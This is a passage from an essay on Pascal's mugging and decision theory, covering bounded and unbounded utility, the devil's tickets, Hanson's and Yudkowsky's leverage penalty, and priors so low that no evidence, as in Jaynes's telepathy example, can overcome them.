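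The first two premises are in tension. The author supports the first with Leonard Savage's axioms, the conditions on rational choice from which Savage derived both probabilities and utilities. A commenter objected that unbounded utility violates those axioms if they have to cover every conceivable gamble, including ones like St Petersburg. You can restrict the axioms to exclude such gambles, but you then need a reason to do so besides saving the argument.

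The third premise is too strong. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) mentions the "Petrograd" gamble, which always pays one unit more than the St Petersburg gamble. Both have infinite expected utility, yet Petrograd is obviously better. Comparisons of that kind are not enough to settle ordinary decisions, though, so a weaker version of the premise may still hold.

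The "only" in the fourth step depends on the first two premises, which rule out bounded utility and any rule that ignores small probabilities. The author hopes to justify refusing a mugger who asks for a wallet, but even if we grant both premises, the step isn't enough, because a finite expected value can still favour paying him.

The author likes dogmatism because it blocks the argument "We can't rule it out, and the payoff would be enormous," but still lets you be persuaded by a specific reason to think that an action has a small chance of a large effect. For example, in a close election with N voters, your vote has about one chance in N of changing the result, and the result matters to about N people. A penalty proportional to the payoff does not defeat this argument for voting.

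The fifth step compares dogmatic priors with Occam's razor, the informal version of the complexity penalty. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 times in a row. If you began by treating all 2^100 possible sequences of 100 tosses as equally likely, heads and tails are still equally likely on the next toss, because the two sequences that begin with those 99 heads had the same prior. To learn anything, you must start by favouring some sequences, and we favour the simple ones. Experience can't justify this preference, because learning from experience already relies on it. The author's best defence of the razor is practical. We want learning to be possible, and it is possible only if simple hypotheses deserve more credence. If they don't, we could not have learned anything anyway. On this view, the same kind of defence is enough for dogmatic priors.

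One commenter replied that many other assumptions would also make learning possible. For example, you could favour simple worlds in general but add a special preference for one particular complicated world. Usefulness alone is no reason to prefer Occam's razor to that variant, and the author admitted having no good answer.

The defense that "we were doomed anyway" is also less convincing for dogmatism than for the razor. If the world has no simple patterns, nobody can learn to predict it, so a believer in the razor loses nothing by being wrong. But if there is a real chance to save an enormous number of people, someone with ordinary priors could notice it and act, while the dogmatist might pass it up. With a low enough prior, no evidence would change the dogmatist's mind.

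### Beliefs made to suit decisions

The post acknowledges that dogmatism looks like motivated reasoning. We normally work out what the world is like before deciding what to do, but the dogmatist infers that the world doesn't contain certain decisions because they would be awkward. Robin Hanson has offered a factual reason for a similar penalty, which is that few people can each affect many others, but the argument from convergence doesn't use it.

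The author replied that subjective probabilities express preferences rather than describe the world. In Savage's theory, to say that A is more probable than B means that you would rather receive a prize if A happens than the same prize if B happens. So by assigning infinite payoffs a probability of zero, the author is stating how they intend to choose, not claiming that such payoffs are impossible. A commenter suspected that this was circular, since probabilities guide choices and choices fix the probabilities. The author answered that only the prior can be chosen freely, that evidence then changes it by Bayes' rule, and that nobody else has an agreed method for picking priors either.

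That answers the charge of circularity, but Savage's definition creates a different problem for the dogmatist. Which event you would rather bet on is supposed to stay the same whatever the prize, even if it is only ten dollars. A prior set low to stop vast payoffs from dominating your decisions therefore also applies to small bets. The author accepts this for the mugger, and would rather bet on 1,000 heads in a row than on the mugger's story.

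Choosing a prior to keep expected value finite is harder to accept for the singularity. Someone who gave the singularity a credence of 10^-35 to keep decisions manageable would have to prefer a bet that pays ten dollars if a fair coin lands heads 116 times in a row to one that pays ten dollars if the singularity happens. If they would rather take the singularity bet, then by Savage's definition their credence is higher than they claim. Their actual policy is to give vast payoffs less weight, which they could do without changing their credences.

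If the reply is right, the argument from stakes also can't show that the singularity is unlikely. A low probability that only describes how someone chooses is no reason for anyone else to expect that the singularity won't happen.

### Leaving the credences alone

A bounded utility function limits how much any outcome can matter. In the earlier example, suppose that saving more than 1,000 lives counts for no more than saving 1,000. The first three terms are still 2, 4 and 32, but the fourth is now 62.5, each later term is half the one before, and the sum is 163. A less crude function would keep rising towards its limit without reaching it. With such a function, you can believe that a singularity is likely and that 10^58 lives depend on it, yet value saving 10^58 lives only slightly more than saving 10^50.

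The alternative is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and it has recent defenders. With a threshold of 1 in 100, only the first six hypotheses in the example count. The sum is finite, but the sixth term supplies nearly all of it, about 3 × 10^17 lives. Lowering the threshold to 1 in 200 adds the seventh hypothesis and raises the total to about 3 × 10^36. Nobody has a principled reason to choose one threshold over the other, even though the choice affects the total more than anything else in the calculation.

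Small risks can also add up. A driver who ignores a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash on each trip ignores a chance of about 5 per cent over 50,000 trips.

The rule also has a technical flaw. If you describe outcomes finely enough, each one falls below the probability threshold. For example, if a prize is a length of time chosen at random between zero and one year, each exact length has probability zero. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post, proposes merging neighbouring outcomes until the groups are probable enough to count, and then discounting. That works for this prize, although the answer may depend on how you group the outcomes.

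Beckstead and Thomas describe a cleaner version called tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. This method doesn't depend on how finely the outcomes are described, but it still gives odd results near the threshold. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold counts as no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

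A third proposal, in Hiller and Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023), adapts the old reply to Pascal about rival gods. You may discount the mugger's tiny probability of a great reward if there are many other possibilities symmetrical with his, which you hadn't thought of until he spoke. This stays within standard decision theory, but the symmetry has to be almost exact, since finite payoffs do not tie as easily as infinite ones.

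### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Every rule for ranking gambles has some drawback, as Beckstead and Thomas show with a story. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and cut the chance of getting them by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and dies that night.

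If you accept every swap and think the last ticket better than the first, you are reckless, because you would give up any sure thing for a tiny enough chance of a large enough prize. Refusing even one swap makes you timid, because at that point no increase in the prize would make up for a slight fall in its probability. The only way to avoid both is to prefer each ticket to the one before it but not the last to the first. Your preferences are then intransitive, and someone could trade you through the tickets and back to the first, charging a small fee for each trade.

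Someone who maximises expected value is reckless if they treat value as unbounded and timid if they treat it as bounded. Tail discounting is also timid. Dogmatism doesn't remove the problem, because God guarantees the probabilities on the tickets in the thought experiment, so a sceptical prior can't lower them. The post concedes this and calls dogmatism a loophole. A dogmatist's theory is still reckless, though the dogmatist hopes never to face the gambles that would reveal this.

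Timidity is hard to keep within reasonable limits. Suppose a machine has a 0.1 chance of switching on, and will save 1,000 lives if it does. A new model has the same chance of switching on and saves 10,000, except that one time in a hundred it malfunctions and saves 999. The next model saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions, and so on. Each model looks much better than the last. After 1,000 upgrades, the machine saves 10^1,003 lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise none. A timid theory can imply that this is no better than the original machine, and then at least one of the upgrades was not worth having.

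Bounded value also makes decisions depend on people you can't affect. If distant galaxies are already full of happy people, the total may be so near its limit that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty adds almost nothing. Wilkinson calls an argument of this kind the Egyptology argument, since it seems absurd that a choice today should wait for research into how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends its premises against recent critics. ("Fanaticism" is his word for what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness.)

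Recklessness has troubling implications even for people who don't mind long odds. Any reckless theory implies that some gamble, like the St Petersburg game, is better than every one of its possible outcomes, so whatever you won, you would give it up to play again. A reckless person also prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but spend nearly everything on research into infinite payoffs, even as they grow more certain that the research will fail.

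Accepting a timid theory of value may not let you avoid unbounded utilities. If you also have some credence in a reckless theory, and you handle uncertainty between theories by expected utility, the reckless theory's unbounded utilities carry over into your own preferences. Beckstead and Thomas regard this as a possible objection to treating moral uncertainty that way.

*Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) gives another argument for recklessness, which Tarsney finds more compelling than the devil's tickets. The argument starts with 1,000 groups of possible people. One option creates one group, chosen at random. The other has a 1 in 1,000 chance of creating all the groups and otherwise creates nobody. Either way, each possible person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a good life. If only their individual prospects matter, the options are equally good, and the same reasoning applies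 to a trillion groups. Tarsney is not persuaded in the end, because the principles behind the argument contradict each other in gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

He also argues, in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, that rejecting fanaticism in every case conflicts with principles that are very hard to give up, including the rule that preferences shouldn't run in a circle. He thinks rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme gambles and forbids only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. Barrett (2024) is more sympathetic to common sense. *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some arguments for fanaticism count only against the less plausible moderate views, and that the rest raise problems that fanatics also face.

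In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies to Beckstead and Thomas that formal decision theory breaks when values are huge, and that people can then do without it, as they did for most of history. That is a reasonable answer to Pascal's mugger. It helps less with asteroid defence or nuclear war, where the probabilities are small but not absurd and somebody has to set a budget.

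The theories disagree less about decisions of that kind than about the devil's tickets. Tarsney argues that because we are so unsure how much good and bad there is in the rest of the world, any view that meets a minimal standard of rationality must very often rank options by expected value, even when this gives great weight to small probabilities. He allows other rankings only in sufficiently extreme cases.

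## The leverage penalty: why few people can each affect many

A prior that someone sets low to keep decisions manageable is not evidence about the world for anyone else. The economist Robin Hanson gave a better reason for a low prior in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Pascal’s Mugging*. If the fates of many people depend on one person, hardly any of them can be that person. Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Pascal’s Muggle* and called it a leverage penalty.

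The leverage penalty is the same whether the effect is good or bad. A mugger's offer to save N people is penalized as much as a threat to kill N people, because either way the mugger claims that your answer decides the fate of N people.

### Counting the deciders

In the simplest case, there are N people and one of them decides what happens to the rest. Someone picked at random has a 1 in N chance of being that person.

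Responsibility is rarely that simple, so Yudkowsky makes two allowances. He lets up to ten people count as deciders of one outcome, since any of ten engineers might be able to wreck the same spacecraft. He also lets a person's fate be decided on up to ten occasions, since it can depend on more than one event.

To get the general limit, draw a line from each decider to everyone whose fate they decide, with a separate line for each occasion. Nobody has more than 10 × 10 = 100 lines coming in, so a population of M people has at most 100M lines. A person who decides the fate of N people accounts for at least N of them. At most 100M/N people can therefore be in that position, and the chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is at most

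(100M/N) / M = 100/N

whatever the size of the population. Among ten billion people, for example, at most a million can each decide the fate of a million. The allowances themselves matter little. With a thousand deciders and a thousand occasions the limit would be 1,000,000/N, a difference of about 13 bits.

The counting argument holds in any finite world, whatever its laws of physics. It limits how common deciders can be, but it isn't evidence that there are none.

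### Evidence replaces the number

Suppose a stranger offers to save N people, and your prior that the offer is genuine is 1/N. Before any evidence, accepting saves an expected 1/N × N = 1 life. If he names a larger N, the prior falls by the same factor that N grows, so the expected number of lives saved is still one.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of L to 1 raises the expected value to about L lives, as long as L is much smaller than N. Once the evidence is strong enough to make the offer believable, the expected value levels off near N, because no probability can exceed 1.

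| Lives claimed (N) | No evidence | Evidence of 1,000 to 1 | Evidence of a billion to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | 999 | 999,001 |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 | 999 million |
| 10^100 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 billion |

Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who asks for five dollars to save a huge number of lives, then tears open the sky to prove his powers. You think this sight is at least a billion times more probable if he is telling the truth. With a leverage penalty, you still think he is almost certainly lying, since a billion divided by the number of lives he named is a tiny probability. But you give him the five dollars because the expected gain is a billion lives, and you would do the same if he had named a vastly larger number. Yudkowsky thought this more sensible than ignoring the sky, but he found the reasoning "overly clever" and disliked paying at such odds.

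So a linear penalty removes the advantage that a large number would otherwise give a claim, without making large claims less worth acting on than small ones. Whether to act then depends on the strength of the evidence. A steeper penalty, such as 1/N², would count against large claims, but Hanson's argument doesn't support one.

Hanson replied under the 2013 essay that Yudkowsky had not misunderstood him, though he had not thought very much about the suggestion when he made it. He agreed that a leverage factor seemed to deal with the basic problem, but he expected people to come up with new scenarios that would upset it.

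### Why complexity still matters

Under a linear penalty, paying any stranger who makes the mugger's claim five dollars saves one life in expectation, an excellent bargain, even if the stranger offers no evidence. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem by having the victim haggle. The victim asks whether the mugger would save one five-hundredth as many people for a penny, and the mugger agrees. The smaller claim has a prior 500 times higher, so the expected gain is still one life, and the victim pays only the penny.

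A prior of 1/N alone also leaves the sum over all possible offers infinite, so Yudkowsky applies both penalties. A hypothesis that takes K bits to describe, and on which you can affect N people, gets a prior of about 2^-K × 1/N, so it contributes about 2^-K lives to the sum. The repaired priors in the earlier table also had this form, but the only justification there for dividing by the payoff was that it worked.

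The combined penalty also changes the conclusion about the torn sky. If the mugger's story takes 100 bits to describe, its expected value is 2^-100 lives before he does anything. Evidence of a billion to one adds about 30 bits, which raises the expected value to 2^-70 lives, or less than 10^-20. He would need to provide another 70 bits of evidence to raise it to one life. Yudkowsky's figure of a billion lives leaves out complexity, although he meant a billion to one as the minimum strength of the evidence.

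One reader of the essay hoped to derive the leverage penalty from the fact that the probabilities of all possible population sizes must add up to 1. The reader argued that the probability of N people must therefore eventually fall faster than 1/N. This is true for most numbers, but not all. You could give probability 1/2 to a population of 10, 1/4 to 10^10, 1/8 to 10^100 and so on. These add up to 1, yet 1/8 is far larger than 1/10^100. A complexity penalty favours simple numbers in much this way, so we still need Hanson's count to justify the leverage penalty.

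### One enormous life

A reader asked Yudkowsky whether the penalty would still apply if the mugger offered one person a single moment of pleasure N times as intense as an ordinary one. Yudkowsky answered that it would, because a brain would need something like N atoms or N units of computation to have such an experience.

That answer counts physical parts instead of people. Yudkowsky had already proposed a version that counts causal nodes, the individual events in a network of causes and effects. In a finite network, a randomly chosen node has at most about a 100/N chance of being in a unique position to affect N others.

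For a very long life, it is natural to count years instead of people. If someone threatens you with N years of suffering, you can think of yourself as living through one randomly chosen year, and few of those years can determine what happens in all the others.

The leverage penalty works less well when the stakes contain no experiences. In a world of 1,000 agents who care only about paperclips and each control 10^47 of them, counting agents gives no penalty, because every agent has that much leverage. Counting nodes gives a huge penalty, but an agent can overcome it immediately by noticing that it is not a paperclip. So the penalty lasts only if the beings at stake could have had experiences like the decider's. The usual pictures of a vast future full of people or digital minds might meet that condition.

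The people in those pictures may never exist, which raises another difficulty. Suppose 100 settlers decide whether to found a colony that will have a million inhabitants. About one person in 10,000 is a decider if they found it, but everyone is if they refuse. If you reason as though you were drawn at random from these people, finding yourself among the 100 is unsurprising if the colony is never founded. It is therefore stronger evidence against the colony than against the settlers' power to choose. Yudkowsky applies the penalty to potential people anyway, but Hanson's count is best supported when the N people exist whatever the decider does.

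### Why a random draw?

The count gives a frequency. To turn that into a credence about yourself, you also have to assume, roughly, that you should reason as if you were a random member of the population. Yudkowsky asks what priors an agent should have "at the dawn of reasoning", before it knows which agent it is, but nobody has ever been in that position.

A more practical defence is that people who reason this way would be right about as often as they expect. Readers discussing the essay illustrated this with a lottery, and this is a smaller version of their example. Suppose one of a planet's trillion inhabitants has won a lottery, and an official will visit the winner and ask for an identity card. On the same day, pranksters dressed as officials visit one person in a million and steal the card. That makes a million false visits and one real one, so anyone who gets a visit should think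 there is about one chance in a million that it is real.

In the lottery, a bystander who overhears the mugger should find his story no more credible than the victim does, even though the bystander has no leverage. It would be strange if a story's credibility depended on who was being asked for money. A neighbour who watches the visit should give it the same one-in-a-million chance of being real, because people who live next door to a real visit are as rare as real visits.

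The visitor is hard to believe here because there are so many pranksters. If nobody played such pranks, a visit would be convincing even though the odds against winning are a trillion to one.

### Copies and policies

Alex Mennen, writing on LessWrong in 2017, argued that a rational agent who values N lives N times as much as one life should not use the penalty at all. He described a hypothesis in which there are N copies of you, and a being who runs the world as a simulation will disguise itself, approach one copy, ask for five dollars, and kill all the others if that copy refuses. Some copy is certain to be approached, so nothing in the hypothesis is improbable by a factor of N.

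Mennen thinks it is irrelevant that you were very unlikely to be the copy who got the request. On his view, you should choose the policy that would have looked best before you knew which copy you were, an approach called updateless decision theory. A policy of paying saves N lives if the hypothesis is true, and the hypothesis's probability, though low, is far higher than 1/N.

A commenter replied that a world with N copies of you would also contain a great many ordinary liars. Suppose one copy in ten billion meets one. Then a policy of paying costs N/10^10 copies five dollars each. Both the cost and the benefit are proportional to N, so N cancels. If you value a life at five million dollars, paying is the better policy only if the probability of a truthful mugger is above about one in 10^16. This calculation removes the mugger's number, as Hanson's penalty does, but without treating you as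 a draw from a population.

In a 2018 follow-up, Mennen accepted the point and then extended his own argument. The possibility that there are N² copies, of whom N meet a real simulator, each with power over N others, favours paying. The possibility of N² copies and only liars favours refusing, and the possibility of N³ copies and N² simulators favours paying again. He compared this to the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which doesn't converge. Hanson's argument limits the share of people who can be deciders, but not how many people there might be. Mennen concluded that if the expected population is infinite and value is linear, expected utility is undefined, so the agent has no reason to pay or to refuse.

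Yudkowsky could answer that his combined penalty would give each larger world less weight. But that depends on dividing a fixed amount of probability among the people in a world, and Mennen gives a reason for someone with linear values not to do this. Suppose there is an even chance that the world contains one person or two, and everyone may bet on which. If there are two people, the bet on two pays out twice, so someone who cares about total winnings should bet as if the larger world were twice as probable. This rule, called the self-indication assumption, multiplies the weight of a world of N people by N, which cancels the 1/N from dividing the probability. The only remaining reason to doubt the mugger is then that equally large worlds contain liars.

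### Infinite worlds

Yudkowsky limits the count to finite networks of causes, and suggests that if the problem arises only with infinity, infinity may be the source of it. But the problem is serious if the universe is infinite.

If each person decides the fate of ten others, and each of those decides the fate of ten more, without end, then everybody has a leverage of ten even though nobody's fate has more than one decider. With a trillion in place of ten, everybody has a leverage of a trillion. A finite chain has to stop, and with ten at each step, about 90 per cent of people are in the last generation and decide nobody's fate. Leverage is rare in a finite chain because of these people, but an infinite chain has no last generation.

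Even where deciders look rare, an infinite population has no definite proportion of them. With one decider for every million other people, both groups are infinite, so you could list everyone in an order that alternates between the two, and deciders would look like half the population.

To recover a proportion, you need a way to weight people. Yudkowsky looked for a reality in which the combined penalty would give the true frequencies, and arrived at a version of the physicist Max Tegmark's multiverse, in which every mathematical structure exists. Each universe gets an amount of "reality fluid" that halves with every extra bit in its description, and each of its N causal nodes gets 1/N of that amount. The total amount of fluid is finite, so sums over everything that exists can converge.

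He took some encouragement from quantum mechanics, where the quantities that determine the probabilities of outcomes flow between configurations while their total stays the same. But he gave the fluid an absurd name to show how confused he felt, and admitted that he liked the picture partly because it makes the sums converge. The picture also requires either that only finite universes exist or that there is a definite way to divide the fluid within an infinite universe. He first called the whole problem "semi-open" and later changed that to "wide-open".

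Mennen agrees that such a weighting would remove his strongest objection, but he sees little reason to believe that one exists. The weighting would also change the mugger's claim. If the total weight of everything is 1, a being can control N times your weight only if your weight is at most 1/N, so the mugger would have to persuade you that you matter far less than you thought. Provided that no being's life can be arbitrarily good or bad relative to its weight, total value also has a limit, and the leverage penalty becomes a form of bounded utility.

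### Is it why people refuse?

Zvi Mowshowitz, another LessWrong writer, responded to Yudkowsky and Mennen in 2017. He gives the mugger's story a probability far above five in a googolplex, but he would still refuse to pay in the alley and would pay only once the sky opened. He argues that someone known to pay for a story alone encourages more people to come with stories, just as muggers carry guns because victims pay when threatened with them. Tearing the sky open costs more than five dollars, so anyone who can do it has no need to lie for the money.

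He called the leverage penalty "a crude hack" that adjusts probabilities because people treat their values as fixed. He would keep two parts of it, which are not rewarding people for saying larger numbers and applying Bayes' rule properly when you seem to have unusual influence. But he thinks you should be more interested if a careful calculation shows a larger impact, and a strictly linear penalty does not allow that.

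Incentives alone don't give you enough reason to refuse the mugger. As a commenter pointed out, if you value lives without limit and apply no leverage penalty, even a tiny chance that the mugger is honest outweighs all the money that liars could take from you. Mowshowitz replied partly that paying muggers can be expected to save at most about one life per person, which is close to Hanson's count.

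Mennen thinks people refuse because their values are bounded. He offers a choice between a guaranteed civilisation of 10^100 happy people and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 10^102 happy people and a 90 per cent chance of immediate extinction. The gamble has ten times the expected number of lives, but he believes almost everyone would reject it. A leverage penalty can't explain that, because none of the probabilities is small enough.

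Mennen also has a test for whether anyone really holds a credence of 1/N. After showing overwhelming signs of his power, the mugger mentions that if his story is true, so is another unlikely claim, which you will later have a chance to bet on with somebody else. Under a leverage penalty, his story is still so improbable that the remark shouldn't change the odds you accept. Mennen expects that most people would be cautious but would treat the remark as a betting tip.

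## When a prior is so low that no evidence can raise it

If N is large enough, no evidence can move someone far from an initial credence of 1/N. Yudkowsky named his essay *Pascal's Muggle* after such a person, using the Harry Potter word for someone without magic. In the essay's first version of the alley scene, nobody pays.

The mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. You refuse because you think the chance that you could affect so many people is about one in a googolplex. He tears open the sky, and you hear people in the next street screaming, so they can see it too, but you still refuse. He asks whether it would help if he rearranged the planets and waited for observatories to confirm it, and you tell him that nothing would help. You are willing to believe that he runs the simulation you live in, but not that he will save a googolplex people if you pay him, so he leaves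 without saving the people he would have saved for five dollars.

The refusal looks absurd once the sky has opened, although it rests on the same reasoning that looked like common sense before. A prior of one in a googolplex is 1 in 10^(10^100), and evidence that favors the claim by a billion to one reduces the exponent, 10^100, by only 9.

### The dark energy equations

In the story's next scene, you are a physicist, and a colleague brings you an explanation of dark energy. Her equations are very simple and exactly fit petabytes of telescope data. You work out that if they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to run computations and create about a googolplex people. Those people will never exist if we destroy ourselves first, so people on Earth now could affect a googolplex lives. You therefore tell her that the equations must be wrong.

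She suggests that the equations might be right but that her actions might happen to have no net effect on whether those people ever live. You reply that only about a hundred billion people have lived, so her influence on the future could hardly be less than one part in ten trillion. That doesn't help, because dividing a googolplex by ten trillion reduces its exponent by only 13.

This refusal is harder to defend than the one in the alley, because nobody is asking you for money and physicists regularly accept theories on this kind of evidence.

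The scene does exaggerate the damage to physics. The leverage penalty applies to the claim that you can affect a googolplex people. The equations imply that claim only if our descendants could get far enough to use dark energy and people alive now can influence whether they do. With enough telescope data, Bayes' rule would lead you to accept the equations and deny one of those two conditions. You would make the same astronomical predictions as your colleague. But you would be certain, to within about one part in a googolplex, that nothing anyone does today could affect whether those people exist, and nobody knows enough about wars or politics to be that certain.

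### The most evidence one person can receive

Yudkowsky's objection depends on a limit to how strong a person's evidence can be. Suppose your senses deliver a megabit per second for a century, or about 3 × 10^15 bits, and each bit independently has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong. A single bit can then have a likelihood ratio of at most about a trillion to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all the bits gives a maximum of about 10^(4×10^16) to 1 for the century. Yudkowsky uses a looser limit of 10^(10^26), which he calls the absurd maximum.

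The table compares these limits with the evidence that various priors would need to reach even odds.

| | Bits of evidence |
|---|---|
| Needed for a prior of 1 in a million | 20 |
| Needed for a prior of 1 in 10^80 | 266 |
| Needed for a prior of 1 in a googol | 332 |
| Most that a century of sensory data could supply | 1.3 × 10^17 |
| Yudkowsky's looser limit | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| Needed for a prior of 1 in a googolplex | 3.3 × 10^100 |

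The highest estimates of the number of future lives are therefore far below the limit, and a googolplex is so far above it that no correction to the assumptions could bring it within the limit. Yudkowsky adds that the chance of all your neurons spontaneously rearranging in a way that fakes the evidence is greater than one in a googolplex.

The possibility of error limits how far evidence can raise a prior. Probability theory alone would let you assign a one-in-a-googolplex chance to ever seeing the sky open if the mugger were lying. Seeing it open once would then convince you that the mugger was telling the truth. But to assign so low a chance, you would have to be practically certain in advance that no dream, drug or brain disease could produce that sight.

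### A prior of exactly zero

If your prior is zero, your odds are zero, and multiplying them by any likelihood ratio leaves them at zero. In *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), a chapter of his textbook on probability, the physicist E. T. Jaynes asks how likely it is that a Mr Smith can always guess the number you have written down. He writes that zero is "too dogmatic", because no amount of evidence could then change your mind. Yudkowsky says that odds of one in a googolplex have much the same effect for a human being.

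People who want to keep expected value finite sometimes assign infinite payoffs a prior of zero. Suppose one of them wakes up in what seems to be the biblical Heaven and lives there for thousands of years. They would still have to be certain that it will end one day. They might answer that they have probably gone mad. That answer is less convincing if they instead see our descendants settle one region of space after another and pass every limit that physicists had proposed.

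A zero prior for eternity does limited damage, though. Someone who holds it can still learn to expect another million or trillion years, because those possibilities had positive priors. They can only be wrong about whether the years ever end. The singularity as Chalmers defines it doesn't require anything to be infinite, so a zero prior for infinite payoffs doesn't justify one for the singularity.

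### Fraud and hallucination

The limit of 10^(4×10^16) assumes that errors in your senses are independent, but they often occur together. If you are dreaming, for example, everything you see is wrong at once. If madness or trickery had a one-in-a-billion chance of giving you the same experience when the claim is false, the experience has a likelihood ratio of at most a billion to 1, however vivid it is.

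Jaynes gives a real example in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, a section of the same chapter. In a reported telepathy experiment, a woman guessed cards 37,100 times, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. By luck she should have got about 7,420 right, give or take 77, but she reportedly got 9,410. *miracles and why not to believe them*, a LessWrong post, puts the probability of that result by pure luck at about 3 × 10^-139. Compared with luck, the hypothesis that she could guess right 25 per cent of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 10^136, or some 450 bits. Taken at face value, that is far more than enough to overcome a prior of one in 10^80.

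Jaynes was not persuaded, even though his prior for telepathy was not zero but about one in ten billion. Many other things could have produced such a report, including careless records, a hidden mirror, unreported bad days and fabrication. He called all of these "deception", whether intended or not. If deception is as likely as telepathy to produce the report, the report rules out luck but does not change the odds between telepathy and deception.

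If you thought beforehand that there was a one in a thousand chance of deception that would produce such a result, the report raises the probability of telepathy from one in ten billion to about one in ten million. That is a thousandfold increase, so about 10 of the 450 bits of evidence remain. A higher score would make no difference, because it would only rule out luck more firmly. Jaynes notes that later evidence supported the suspicion of deception in these experiments.

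More evidence of the same kind can even reduce your confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models a police line-up. Based on earlier experiments, it assumes that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. It adds a 1 per cent chance that the line-up is biased, in which case every witness has a 90 per cent chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If you start at even odds, three unanimous witnesses bring the probability of guilt to about 94 per cent, but ten bring it down to about 59 per cent. Ten witnesses to a fair line-up would hardly ever all agree, so their agreement suggests that the line-up is biased. On these figures, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 per cent.

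This problem arises because the same failure could affect all the witnesses. Gunn and colleagues also consider a laboratory test that is much less accurate, but still useful, when contaminated. As positive results accumulate, confidence first falls and then rises again, because even a weak test settles the question if you repeat it often enough.

You can also look for evidence that would fail for different reasons. If nine observations each have a likelihood ratio of a billion to 1 and their errors are independent, their combined ratio is 10^81 to 1, which is enough to overcome a prior of one in 10^80. Jaynes describes something similar on a small scale. He and a colleague found a way to analyse signals with a resolution orders of magnitude better than the usual method, and other researchers did not believe them, though he thinks people would have accepted a 50 per cent improvement at once.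 So they gave away their programs, and doubters could test the method on their own data instead of having to trust its inventors.

Evidence also overcame a low prior for meteorites. In Laplace's youth, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore. In 1803, a fall at Laigle left fragments that French scientists could study, and they changed their minds, as did Laplace.

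### A modest prior with no way out

You can also become unable to learn when you start with a much higher prior. Suppose you think there is one chance in a million that you are in a position to do something enormously important. Twenty bits of evidence would bring you to even odds. But then it occurs to you that most people who believe such things about themselves are deluded, and that deluded people also have arguments they find convincing. So you discount your arguments, and for the same reason you discount any further argument that you are not deluded.

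In effect, you have given every piece of evidence a likelihood ratio of 1, so your credence will never move from one in a million. Yudkowsky objects that such a person accepts the low prior without question but doubts any evidence that could overcome it. He thinks the same reasoning should make you doubt that you live on Earth at this early date, which would be an even rarer position if the future is vast.

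It is often reasonable to discount your own feeling of certainty, since many deluded people feel certain too. The mistake is to assume that they would also have all your other evidence. A crank can be as confident as an astronomer, but he can't make a stranger's telescope show what he predicted. Jaynes was just as suspicious of the telepathy report, but evidence could have changed his mind, because a good enough experiment could make deception less probable than telepathy.

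People can make the same mistake about the singularity, whatever the size of the stakes. Past enthusiasts' failed predictions justify a low prior, but one that about ten bits of evidence could overcome. Someone who dismisses each new AI result as more enthusiasm, without checking whether it would have occurred even if no singularity were coming, will never get those ten bits.

### Acting on a claim you still reject

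Yudkowsky partly defends the Muggle by arguing that, under a linear leverage penalty with no added complexity penalty, seeing the sky torn open is reason enough to pay the mugger.

Anyone who gives this reply concedes the point about belief. The victim pays while thinking that the mugger is almost certainly lying, and would refuse an even ten-dollar bet that he is telling the truth. The reply also doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether the claim is true. A physicist might think there was a negligible chance that human choices could affect a googolplex lives and still spend her career trying to protect them, but she would give the wrong answer if you asked her what the future was likely to hold.

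### Perhaps you have gone mad

Another defence is that the Muggle is right. If you saw the sky tear open and a man in black robes ask for five dollars, madness or a drugged drink would explain it better than a real power to save a googolplex people.

Hanson's argument strongly supports this. If the mugger is telling the truth, at least a googolplex people exist, and only about a hundred of them can each decide the fate of that many others. Even if only one person in 10^(10^26) hallucinated an experience exactly like yours, the hallucinators would vastly outnumber the people who really had that power, so nearly everyone who believed they had it would be wrong.

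But this defence still depends on the size of the number. If the man in robes offered to save a thousand people, you could ask your neighbours what they saw, check the photographs and wait a week to see whether you recovered. Each check would make madness less probable, and in the end you might reasonably believe him. If he offered to save a googolplex of people, you would know before you started that no series of checks would be enough. Madness also explains the torn sky much better than it explains the dark energy equations, which any physicist can compare with the data. If you doubt your sanity so much that you reject those as well, you should also doubt the reasoning that led you to the leverage penalty.

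### Admitting that the prior was wrong

Yudkowsky would rather throw out the old prior than multiply it by a likelihood ratio. In his imagined exchange, he first refuses the mugger and admits that this implies a credence of about one divided by the number of lives at stake. When the sky opens, he says he will have to rethink a lot of things, hands over the five dollars, and asks to hear why his prior was wrong.

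He justifies this by pointing out that nobody has unlimited computing power. Suppose you believe some mathematical axioms and give a theorem a credence of 50 per cent because you can't tell whether it follows from them. Someone shows you a lemma that makes the theorem look obvious, and you raise your credence to 91 per cent. You have learned more about what your axioms imply without changing them. Similarly, a person never works out a full prior over all possible worlds, and a shocking observation can reveal a mistake in the part they did work out.

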